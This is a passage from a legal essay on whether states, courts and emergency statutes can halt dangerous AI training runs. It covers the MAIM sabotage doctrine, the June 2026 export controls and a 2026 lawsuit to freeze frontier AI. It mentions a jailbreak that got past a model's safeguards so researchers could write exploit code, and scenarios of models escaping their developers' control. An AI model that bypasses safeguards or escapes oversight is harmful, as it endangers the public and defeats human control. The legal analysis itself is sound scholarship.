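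### Whether a training run can be an armed attack

A nuclear programme belongs to a government that could decide to use the resulting weapon, whereas the developer of a dangerous AI model may be a private company, and its government may simply not have intervened. States have claimed self-defence against non-state groups, notably Islamic State in Syria, but Islamic State was already using violence. If a model escaped its developer's control and caused harm, there might be no human attacker at all.

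Training a model consists of running calculations in a data centre, which does not look much like force. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024), the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen thought Chinese AI development "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, which therefore could not respond in self-defence. They were discussing strategic competition, not AI that might escape human control, but the obstacle is the same because nobody has used force or prepared to use it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the related political point that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to keep a nuclear-armed rival from an "ostensibly harmless activity".

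It is also unclear what intent would mean if the feared harm is an accident. Oakley asks for intent as well as capability, and in the *Oil Platforms* case the Court considered whether Iran had laid mines with the specific intention of harming American ships. A developer that loses control of its model has no such intention and would probably be among the victims. Some lawyers hold that whether force amounts to an armed attack depends on its scale and effects, not on anybody's state of mind. On that view, if an AI system crippled another country's hospitals and power grid, that might be an armed attack even if no human had ordered it, but the months of training beforehand would not be. International law has a separate plea of necessity for dangers that nobody intends, but that plea does not excuse aggression.

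*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, which is a level threshold. Members would presume that anyone whose AI development broke the treaty's limits without authorisation was aiming for superintelligence. Citing Article 51, the draft would let a member take necessary and proportionate action, up to destroying AI hardware, if credible evidence shows that someone is doing prohibited work of this kind or "imminently intends" to. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

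This draft applies imminence to the start of the forbidden work, which might come years before any harm. Among members, the agreement could count as advance consent, which is a recognised exception to the ban on force. But the draft also authorises action against countries that never signed it and so have not consented, and the members cannot widen Article 51 against those countries by agreeing among themselves. The draft cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but they are better evidence of how states will act than of what the law allows.

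A government might answer that its survival is at stake and that no law can require it to wait. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state may lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence, when its survival is at stake. Dill finds that the law in practice lets the victim of an armed attack decide what its defence should achieve, how much force is proportionate and when to stop, but does not let a state decide for itself whether an armed attack has occurred. In principle, a state could face destruction from a use of force short of an armed attack, and the law would still forbid it to respond with force. Dill thinks this is hard to imagine, because an armed threat big enough to destroy a state would surely count as an armed attack. With AI it is easier to imagine, because the danger could become existential before any person or machine had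 used force.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) focus more on what states will do than on what the law allows. They argue that a country racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, endangers its rivals. It could lose control of the AI, which would put everyone at risk, or keep control and may then be able to dominate other countries. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expected sabotage would have less reason to start.

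The proposal is called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threatened measures escalate from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think that this standoff is already the default but that governments would have to maintain it by making their intentions clear and letting rivals check how their data centres are being used.

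This reasoning avoids the problem of intent, since a rival does not have to show that the developer means any harm. But it treats another country's growing power as sufficient grounds for an attack, which even generous readings of self-defence do not. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the sabotage as preventive. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write instead of projects that states perceive as "imminent threats to their survival". Calling the threat imminent does not satisfy the requirement of an armed attack.

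The Charter also forbids threats of force, and the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. Nuclear deterrence may pass this test because it threatens retaliation for an attack. A threat to bomb a data centre unless a rival stops training AI models may fail it, because the force would be a response to research.

Milder sabotage might be lawful. Corn and Jensen think that most operations to corrupt a rival's training data would not amount to force, in which case the question of imminence would not arise. A separate rule forbids a state to coerce another in matters that each state may decide for itself, but a secret operation that only slowed a project down might not break that rule. Deterrence looks much more like coercion, because it works only if the rival knows about the threat and changes its plans as a result. Although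 openness about the threat would make the standoff safer, it would also weaken the legal defense.

Any such scheme needs a recognisable point for intervention. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the assumption that outsiders can detect some level of AI progress and stop it there, before anyone builds AI smarter than people. A state that could not identify that level could not tell its rival what to avoid, and would struggle to prove that a particular strike was necessary.

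### The fictional developer and a foreign government

Suppose that a foreign government obtains the fictional developer's figures and considers bombing the developer's data centres. The bombing would be unlawful on the strict reading of Article 51, because no armed attack has occurred. Anticipatory self-defence would not justify it either. The chance of catastrophe is 2% within three months and 18% within 27 months, far below virtual certainty, and nobody can say where the harm would begin or who would inflict it.

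Oakley's test is more favourable to the foreign government, but the government would still fail the first condition, because neither the developer nor its home state has threatened anyone. Raising the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 90% would not change this, since even a nearly certain accident is not an armed attack. The government might have an argument under the third condition if it could show that it would be unable to stop the project after another two quarters. To meet the second, it would have to show that inspections, a negotiated pause and an appeal to the Security Council had failed or had no realistic prospect of success.

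A change in intentions would matter more. Suppose that in the fourth quarter the developer's home state announced that it would use the next model to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. The pace of progress would be the same, but Oakley could point to both a threatened attack and the trajectory that would make it possible. Supporters of anticipatory self-defence would want to know how soon the model would be ready, and the trend would help them estimate this.

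The developer's home state could act even if there were no attacker. Closing a data centre on its own territory is not a use of force against another country, so the government would need only authority under its own law to order the closure.

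## Emergency powers and how near a danger they require

Emergency laws are an obvious place to look for domestic authority to close a data centre. Several important American emergency statutes do not require the danger to be near, even though the word "emergency" usually implies urgency, and one does not describe the danger at all.

### The president's emergency powers

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to bring presidents' use of emergency powers under some control, but the Act's trigger is almost circular. Under the U.S. Code's *National Emergencies* chapter, if another statute grants special powers "during the period of a national emergency", the president "is authorized to declare such national emergency". The Act does not define "national emergency", and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, finds no statutory limit on what qualifies apart from the word "emergency"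 itself.

The U.S. president alone decides whether to declare a national emergency, and does not have to find that the danger is likely, grave or close. He must publish the declaration, send it to Congress and, under 50 U.S.C. § 1631, specify which statutes he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, which presidents routinely do. Congress can end it earlier, but the president can veto the resolution, so this usually takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

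Courts seldom examine whether an emergency exists. When environmental groups challenged President Trump's declaration of an emergency at the Mexican border, a federal district judge in Washington held in 2020 that whether an emergency existed was a political question, not one for judges to decide. Courts are more willing to rule on whether Congress granted the power a president has used.

To stop a training run, the president would need both an emergency declaration and a statute that it activates. Congress wrote most such statutes for wars, embargoes and natural disasters. A section of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication, but only after proclaiming a "state or threat of war". A data centre that trains models is also not obviously such a facility.

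The emergency law presidents use most often is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad (*50 USC 1701*). The president has to declare an emergency over that particular threat and may not use the powers for anything else. These requirements restrict the kind of threat and its origin, but not when it will do harm.

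In 2025 Trump declared that "large and persistent" trade deficits, which the United States had run for decades, were an "unusual and extraordinary threat" under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. He imposed a tariff of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs. It lets the president "regulate" imports, but in their view that does not include a power to tax. The justices did not rule on the government's argument that courts could not review the declaration of emergency, because the tariffs were unlawful even if the emergency was real. A lower court, the Court of International Trade, had also held that Trump's tariffs over drug smuggling did not "deal with" the smuggling, as the Act requires, but only put pressure on foreign governments.

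In a part of the tariff opinion that only two colleagues joined, Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the argument that courts should read emergency statutes generously. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's remark that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", from the 1952 case in which the Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Roberts also cited the Court's refusal in 2022 to let a workplace safety agency impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million people. Covid was killing Americans every day, so even a present danger did not expand the power Congress had granted. The dissenters in the tariff case would have relaxed this approach for foreign affairs, but that exception would be harder to claim for an AI laboratory in San Francisco.

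An order to stop a training run would fit the text of the Act better than a tariff did. The president may "prevent or prohibit" the use of property in which a foreign national has any interest, and a developer with foreign investors might own such property. But a model that escapes the control of its American developer is not a foreign threat. The president would need to show a foreign threat, for example that another government was about to steal the model, and the order would have to deal with that threat. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Act also forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model and its outputs.

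The Defense Production Act of 1950 does not require a declared emergency for its main powers. The president may make companies put government contracts ahead of other work, and may allocate materials, services and facilities as he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Congress has defined national defence to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that he cannot otherwise meet defence needs without serious disruption. Neither finding depends on how soon a danger is expected. Courts generally defer to the president on what defence requires, although a company can argue that an order falls outside the Act.

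Congress designed the Defense Production Act to get things made, so it would be hard to use it simply to ban training a model. The government could reserve a developer's chips or data centres for defence work, which would slow a training run by taking away its computing power. But if officials had no real use for the chips, a court might see this as a shutdown that Congress never authorised. The Act is more useful for gathering information. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that relied on it to make developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not there was evidence of danger. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

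### Laws that require a present or imminent emergency

California's law is more demanding about timing. The *California Emergency Services Act*, part of the state's Government Code, distinguishes several kinds of emergency. According to the text on FindLaw, a "state of war emergency" begins when an enemy attacks or when the federal government warns that an attack is "probable or imminent", even if the governor does nothing. The word "or" means a likely attack can count before it is near, so for this one danger a forecast from the federal government is enough.

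To proclaim a "state of emergency" in California, the governor must find "conditions of disaster or of extreme peril" to people and property. The statute lists causes such as fires, epidemics, droughts and cyberterrorism. The peril must already exist, but the worst of the harm may still lie ahead, as when reservoirs are running low. The California Government Code's *State Of Emergency* (2009) article also requires the governor to have a request from a local official or find that local authorities cannot cope. The proclamation may cover an area "likely to be affected", such as a town in the path of a fire.

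A 2005 version of the California Code listed the Year 2000 problem, the expected failure of computers that stored years as two digits, among the possible causes of a "sudden and severe energy shortage". Engineers had predicted that failure years in advance and knew the exact date, but under the code the emergency was the shortage rather than the prediction.

California courts consider whether the statutory conditions for an emergency exist, but they give the governor considerable discretion. In 2008 a state appeals court upheld Governor Schwarzenegger's proclamation of an emergency over prison overcrowding, which had built up over many years. However, the danger to prisoners and guards was already present. During a state of emergency, the governor may exercise the state's general power to protect health and safety within the affected area. That power is probably broad enough to halt a training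 run there, but it would not extend to a data centre in Nevada.

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend some rights in a war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. In the *Greek Case* (1969), army officers claimed that they had seized power to prevent a communist takeover. The European Commission of Human Rights held that an emergency must be actual or imminent, affect the whole nation, threaten the organised life of the community and be too serious for ordinary measures, and it found that Greece had not shown one. The European Court of Human Rights has since applied the test more flexibly. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), it accepted the emergency that Britain declared after the September 11 attacks, even though al-Qaeda had not yet struck Britain. The Court reasoned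 that a state need not wait for disaster before acting. Britain faced a group that had just killed thousands of people and wanted to kill more, which is stronger evidence of an imminent emergency than a rate of technical progress. A European government might not need Article 15 to close a data centre, since the Convention already permits states to control the use of property in the general interest.

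### The export controls of June 2026

The American government took two advanced AI models out of service in the summer of 2026 without declaring an emergency over them. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Fable was a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse, and Anthropic had released it to the public that week. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

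The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Harvard Law Review essay identifies two provisions in the letter. One was a regulation on exports for military-intelligence use in countries including China and Russia. The other was a section of the Act that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation requires a finding of an unacceptable risk that an export will serve such a use. Neither provision requires the harm to be imminent, or even likely soon.

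The department's legal ground did not match the reason officials gave elsewhere. The letter gave no details of the security concern, but *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials told the company they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used it to find software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Two days after Kahn's report, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to these concerns.

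Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. If so, taking Fable offline protected very little, which is an objection about necessity rather than imminence. Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked the commerce secretary in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether similar models remained available and whether the department had first requested a voluntary pause. They also asked for the factual basis of the finding about military intelligence.

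Officials relied on evidence of a capability that somebody had already demonstrated, not on a trend. Even so, the two sides disagreed about how dangerous the capability was. They had also clashed before. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a contract dispute, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. That history does not prove the jailbreak was a pretext, but the department's broad discretion and failure to explain itself made the suspicion hard to dispel.

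It is also doubtful that export law covers what the department did. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives answers to prompts but never obtains the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the law applies most clearly to a model's weights. He points out that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. The Harvard Law Review essay compares a model's answers to a program's object code. The regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

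Judicial review of decisions under the 2018 Act is narrow because Congress exempted them from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies. A company can still argue that the department went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, and a legal technology firm sued on both grounds on 23 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos on 26 June. The department withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June.

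The models had been offline for 18 days. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases, and promised to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to impose the controls again but did not define what would justify them. Spencer Fane contrasts this with an executive order of 2 June, in which Trump had set up voluntary testing of new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Lawmakers have since proposed powers specifically for AI, including those in the AI Kill Switch Act, which DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes.

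This one episode shows that a government can end public access to a model within hours when the developer cooperates. But the order did not prohibit training, and the department did not have to check whether anyone was secretly continuing a run.

### Whether the broadest powers have the loosest timing

The federal statutes suggest that the more power a law gives the executive, the less it requires about timing. The pattern does not hold up well once other laws are included:

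| Law | What it allows | How near the danger must be |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | Use of powers in other statutes | No requirement |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Control of property and transactions with a foreign interest | No requirement |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for defence contracts, allocation of resources | No requirement |
| Export Control Reform Act | Licences for particular exports | No requirement |
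| California state of emergency | Most of the state's power to protect health and safety, in the affected area | Disaster or extreme peril already exists |
| California state of war emergency | Wide powers throughout the state | Attack has begun or is "probable or imminent" |
| European Convention, Article 15 | Suspension of some human rights | Emergency is actual or imminent |

In these examples, broader powers require a nearer danger. The power to require a licence for one company's product is fairly narrow and has no timing requirement, while the far broader power to suspend human rights has a strict one. A California governor gains more control over daily life in a state of emergency than a president gains from most federal declarations, and must find that the peril already exists. Endangerment statutes, which let agencies act on a risk before harm occurs, do not fit this pattern, because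 many contain the word "imminent" although the powers they grant are limited.

A better explanation is that legislators restrict powers in different ways. Congress limited the economic powers to threats of foreign origin and the production powers to uses connected with defence, and left the timing to the president. California and the drafters of the European Convention granted powers over almost any subject, so they limited them by the state of the danger instead. California's war emergency is an exception, since a merely probable attack triggers very wide powers. Legislators may have accepted this because a nuclear attack would leave no time to convene and vote.

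### The fictional developer in an emergency

If the fictional developer were an American company with a data centre in California, the president could lawfully declare a national emergency because of the company's accelerating progress. A court would probably not question that decision. He would then need a statute that authorises him to respond.

The economic powers would be of little use. If a foreign government were trying to steal the weights, the president could block dealings with that government and its agents, but he would find it difficult to justify a complete halt to training as a response to theft. Under the Defense Production Act, he could demand reports on the developer's training runs and claim some of its computing capacity for genuine defence work, such as testing the model for weaknesses. The trend would help explain why he wanted the reports now.

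Export controls could do more, because the Commerce Department could require a licence before foreign employees handled the weights, and a developer that depended on those employees might have to suspend the run. The department would need to find an unacceptable risk of a prohibited use. Tripling the pace of research is not such a use, although it might support a forecast that the next model would be valuable to foreign intelligence services. American citizens could lawfully continue the same training run, so the licence requirement would do little to reduce the danger of losing control.

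The governor of California has the power that best fits the problem, but trend evidence is least likely to activate it. A 20% chance of catastrophe, spread over several years, is hard to describe as an existing condition of extreme peril. If the estimate rose to 90%, the governor's case would be much stronger, but the president's options would hardly change, because none of the federal triggers depends on probability. The governor's case would be stronger still if one of the developer's models were already attacking hospitals, because it would rest on a disaster instead of a forecast. Even then, the developer might be able to resume the run in another state.

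## Laws under which slow-building harm has counted as imminent

Environmental law offers the best authority for treating a slow-building danger as imminent. American courts have held that pollution can be an imminent threat even if nobody falls ill for twenty years, and the International Court of Justice has said that a far-off danger can be imminent if it is certain enough. But judges have been less flexible about remedies than about timing, and have seldom ordered anyone to shut down.

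### Waste and drinking water

The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issue emergency orders when local authorities have not dealt with a contaminant in a water source that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health. The House committee responsible for the bill wanted officials to act early enough to prevent a potential hazard from materialising.

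The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, which governs waste, contains almost the same phrase. At first only the EPA could sue on this ground, and it had to show that waste "is presenting" an endangerment. Trilling (1981), in *"Potential For Harm" As The Enforcement Standard For Section 7003*, counted 61 federal lawsuits under the Act, 59 of which alleged an imminent and substantial endangerment. Congress changed "is presenting" to "may present" in 1980, and in 1984 it gave private citizens the right to sue on the same ground.

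Some landowners in Vermont used that right against an unlined landfill that the city of Burlington had run since the early 1960s. The city had buried some of the waste below the water table, and groundwater flowing through it picked up toxic chemicals and carried them into a wetland. According to the trial court's opinion, *Dague v. City of Burlington* (1989), the landfill supplied about 1,000 of the 500,000 to 600,000 gallons of water that entered the wetland each day, and by then the city was catching about 90% of the contaminated liquid. State officials had tested the area and concluded that there was no imminent and substantial endangerment. But the liquid was toxic to minnows, water fleas and algae, and the trial judge ruled for the landowners.

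The Second Circuit agreed with him in *Dague v. City of Burlington* (1991). It held that harm does not have to be immediate as long as the risk of it is present. It borrowed a sentence from a 1972 pesticide case that lets officials declare an imminent hazard "at any point in a chain of events" that may ultimately harm the public. The Supreme Court later reversed only the part of the decision about lawyers' fees. Taken literally, the borrowed sentence would cover almost any trend-based warning, since every such warning describes a chain of events that may end in harm.

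In *Meghrig v. KFC Western, Inc.* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court read the waste Act more strictly. KFC Western had found petroleum in the soil at its Los Angeles restaurant and spent $211,000 removing it. Three years later it sued the previous owners to recover the cost. The Court ruled against it unanimously because the cleaned soil no longer endangered anyone. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that an endangerment is imminent only if it threatens to occur immediately, then quoted a lower court's view that there must be "a threat which is present now", although people may feel its impact later. The two statements are consistent only if the threat must be immediate but the injury can come later.

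The First Circuit made that distinction explicit in *Maine People's Alliance and Natural Resources Defense Council v. Mallinckrodt, Inc* (2006). The court explained that releasing a carcinogen today creates a near-term threat even if the cancer it may cause is twenty years away. Mallinckrodt ran a chemical plant on the Penobscot River in Maine from 1967 to 1982. Under Mallinckrodt and later owners, the plant put tons of mercury into the river. Sediment downstream contained five times as much mercury as sediment in a comparable river. Microbes were turning the mercury into methylmercury, a more dangerous form that was building up in the food web. The plaintiffs' main expert thought serious harm "highly likely" but admitted he had not done the research needed to be sure. The judges compared his evidence to smoke that justified looking for a fire.

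The plaintiffs at first won only a scientific study of whether the mercury was doing harm and what could be done about it. The trial court made Mallinckrodt pay for the study, which had laboratory costs of about $4 million. Much later, in 2022, a federal judge approved a settlement that committed at least $187 million to cleaning up the river. A court could treat a frontier developer the same way, by ordering independent tests of a model when the evidence is too weak to justify stopping its training.

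Even under this lenient standard, the trial judge in Maine excluded risks that were remote in time, completely speculative or trivial. Courts also want the danger to come from something that exists now. ELR's *Crandall v. Denver, City & County of* (2010) summarises a suit by a current and a former airline employee who said that de-icing fluid at Denver's airport endangered their health. By then crews had stopped de-icing whole aircraft at the gates, but the employees argued that the practice might resume. The Tenth Circuit (2010) ruled against them. An AI developer could try a similar defence by pausing its riskiest work before trial.

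Other statutes measure imminence against the speed of the legal process. OSHA's *Imminent Danger*, a page by the US federal workplace safety agency, defines a workplace danger as imminent if it could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. An Illinois law on transporting hazardous materials, *430 ILCS 30/13*, is more precise. It defines an "imminent hazard" as one substantially likely to cause death or serious injury before officials could complete a hearing about it. Under that definition, a harm expected in ten months is imminent if the hearing would take a year, but not if it would take a month.

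### Acting before the science is settled

Reserve Mining processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and dumped about 67,000 tons of waste rock into Lake Superior every day. The waste contained fibres resembling asbestos, and the city of Duluth got its drinking water from the lake. Doctors knew that inhaling asbestos could cause cancer, but not whether swallowing the fibres could. In April 1974 a federal judge ordered the company to stop immediately, which meant closing the plant. An appeals court suspended his order within two days.

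The Eighth Circuit decided the case the next year, in *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975). It could not say that the fibres were more likely than not to cause harm, but they raised "a reasonable medical concern for the public health", and the court thought this was enough to show that the discharge endangered people. Lawyers often cite the case as authority for acting under uncertainty. But the judges also wrote that the danger was "not imminent" and that nothing required the plant, which supported about 3,000 jobs, to close at once. They required the company to stop polluting the lake but gave it reasonable time to build a disposal site on land, and the dumping continued until 1980.

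In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit went further, upholding by five votes to four an EPA order that refiners reduce the lead in petrol by stages. The EPA had acted under a law that let it control fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers of the additives objected that nobody had proved that lead from car exhausts was harming people. The effect of petrol was hard to isolate because people also absorbed lead from food, water and paint.

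Judge Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that people can be endangered without ever being injured, and that a regulator who must wait for certainty will usually act too late to prevent harm. The EPA could draw conclusions from "trends among facts" and "theoretical projections from imperfect data", but not from hunches or wild guesses. Wright also thought that a small risk of a great harm could endanger the public as much as a large risk of a small one. This is close to Learned Hand's formula, which the Supreme Court no longer uses in speech cases.

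Few judicial opinions are more favourable to a trend-based warning than *Ethyl*. But Congress had given an expert agency the power to decide, so the judges only had to ask whether the agency's reasoning was rational. The law in *Ethyl* also required a danger but not an imminent one, as Mallinckrodt pointed out in the Maine case. The First Circuit agreed that *Ethyl* and *Reserve Mining* were some evidence that "imminent and substantial endangerment" had meant something stricter in 1976, but it thought the waste Act was different because Congress had since added the word "may".

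### Necessity in international law

A government that breaks an international obligation can sometimes plead necessity. The breach must have been its only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The breach must not have seriously damaged an essential interest of another state, and the government must not have helped to cause the situation. Unlike self-defence under Article 51, the plea does not require an attacker.

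In a dispute over the Danube, Hungary tested whether slow-building harm could count as imminent. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build dams, locks and power stations at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary suspended work in 1989, saying the project would ruin wetlands and the wells that supplied Budapest. Slovakia, which inherited the project when Czechoslovakia split up, argued that Hungary had broken the treaty.

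In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice accepted that a state's natural environment can be an essential interest. It said that imminence means immediacy or proximity and requires far more than possibility. But it added that a peril might still be imminent, however far off, if the state could show when it acted that the peril was "certain and inevitable". Two years earlier, the Alaska court in *Ha v. State* had held that inevitable harm is not enough to make harm imminent in self-defence.

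Hungary still lost. The Court found that the dangers Hungary feared were mostly long-term and, above all, still uncertain in 1989. Hungary also had other options, such as treating the water or putting gravel into the river to stop the bed from eroding near Budapest's wells. Its own conduct counted against it too, because it had asked to speed up the works and then suspended them three months later. Both sides had submitted a great deal of scientific evidence, but the Court did not need to decide whose was better, because Hungary had failed to prove that the peril was certain enough.

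A government that broke an investment treaty by closing a foreign company's data centre might plead necessity. It would have to show that catastrophe was practically inevitable without the closure and that inspections or a conditional licence would not have worked. The plea would be especially hard to make if the government had subsidised the data centre.

### Climate risks

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and courts have read it as requiring governments to act against a "real and immediate" risk of death. The Dutch environmental group Urgenda argued that climate change was such a risk, and in 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands agreed. It held that "immediate" means that the risk directly threatens the people concerned, even if it will take decades to harm them.

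The court ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. It had unusually good evidence for that figure. The government accepted the findings of the UN's climate panel, which had described cuts of 25% to 40% as necessary for developed countries, and the government had once planned a 30% cut itself. The judges let the government decide how to reduce emissions.

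In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women won a similar case at the European Court of Human Rights. The Court found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. The country had missed its 2020 emissions target and had not calculated its remaining carbon budget. As in the Dutch case, the Court let the government choose the measures.

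The Swiss judgment applies a stricter test for timing. For the right to life, the European Court described a "real and imminent" risk as a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat with some closeness in time to the harm. Four women who had also sued as individuals lost because they could not show that climate change affected them intensely enough or that they had a pressing need for individual protection. A person who sued because AI might one day kill everyone would have the same problem, since the danger would not affect her more than anyone else.

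These judgments concern a government's duty to protect people. They might help someone trying to make a European state regulate frontier AI, but they do not give a court the power to stop a company.

### Court orders against future harm

In American federal courts, a plaintiff suing over harm that has not happened yet needs standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. She must meet a further test to get an order before trial.

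In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they had no standing, because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and theirs depended on a chain of possibilities. The government would have to target their contacts, choose this law over its other powers, get a court's approval and succeed in intercepting something, and the plaintiffs would have to be part of the intercepted conversation. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five happening would be about 33%. The plaintiffs had spent money to avoid surveillance, but the Court said people cannot create standing by paying to avoid a harm that is not imminent.

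*Clapper* is slightly less strict than the phrase "certainly impending" suggests, because the Court acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm. Seven years earlier, in the Maine case, the First Circuit had required a "substantial probability" and found it, partly because local people reasonably refused to eat fish from the river. The mercury was already in that river, whereas the plaintiffs in *Clapper* did not know whether the government had intercepted any of their communications.

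*Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) sets the test for preliminary injunctions, which are orders that apply until a court decides the case. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar off southern California because it could injure whales. Lower courts had required only a possibility of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court held that such harm must be likely. A plaintiff must also show that she will probably win, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that the order would serve the public interest. The Court thought the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any harm to the whales. A frontier AI developer could similarly argue that a pause would put the country behind China. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, pointed out that courts had often used a sliding scale, accepting a lower likelihood of harm when the plaintiff's case was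 otherwise very strong.

### The suit to halt frontier AI development

On 12 November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a state court in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute that lets judges forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The groups also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) explains as harm to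 public health and enjoyment.

According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the plaintiffs want the court to prohibit any model more capable than each company's best on the day of filing. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI. The first request would in effect cap capabilities at their current level, and the second would directly restrict the process behind the trend in AI progress.

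The complaint first cites past incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, and a false report that a model sent to the Philadelphia police. It then claims that today's frontier systems are "the least capable they will ever be". Much of its evidence about the future comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and the company told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

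Such admissions make it awkward for the companies to dismiss the danger as fantasy. But a 25% chance is well short of likely, and an executive's estimate does not explain how the harm would happen. The incidents are better evidence because they show systems already acting outside their developers' control. They support an order against careless testing more directly than an order to stop building new models. Hetzscholdt thinks the plaintiffs have good evidence of safety problems but a much harder case for the injunction they want. He objects that they treat an incomplete understanding of AI models as an inability to control them, although people also use aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict perfectly.

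The state court may let the plaintiffs go further than a federal court would. *Clapper* does not bind California's courts, though the unfair competition law requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time countering an insurer's policy. *Winter* does not bind the state's courts either, and they weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime.

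As of 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on the plaintiffs' claims.

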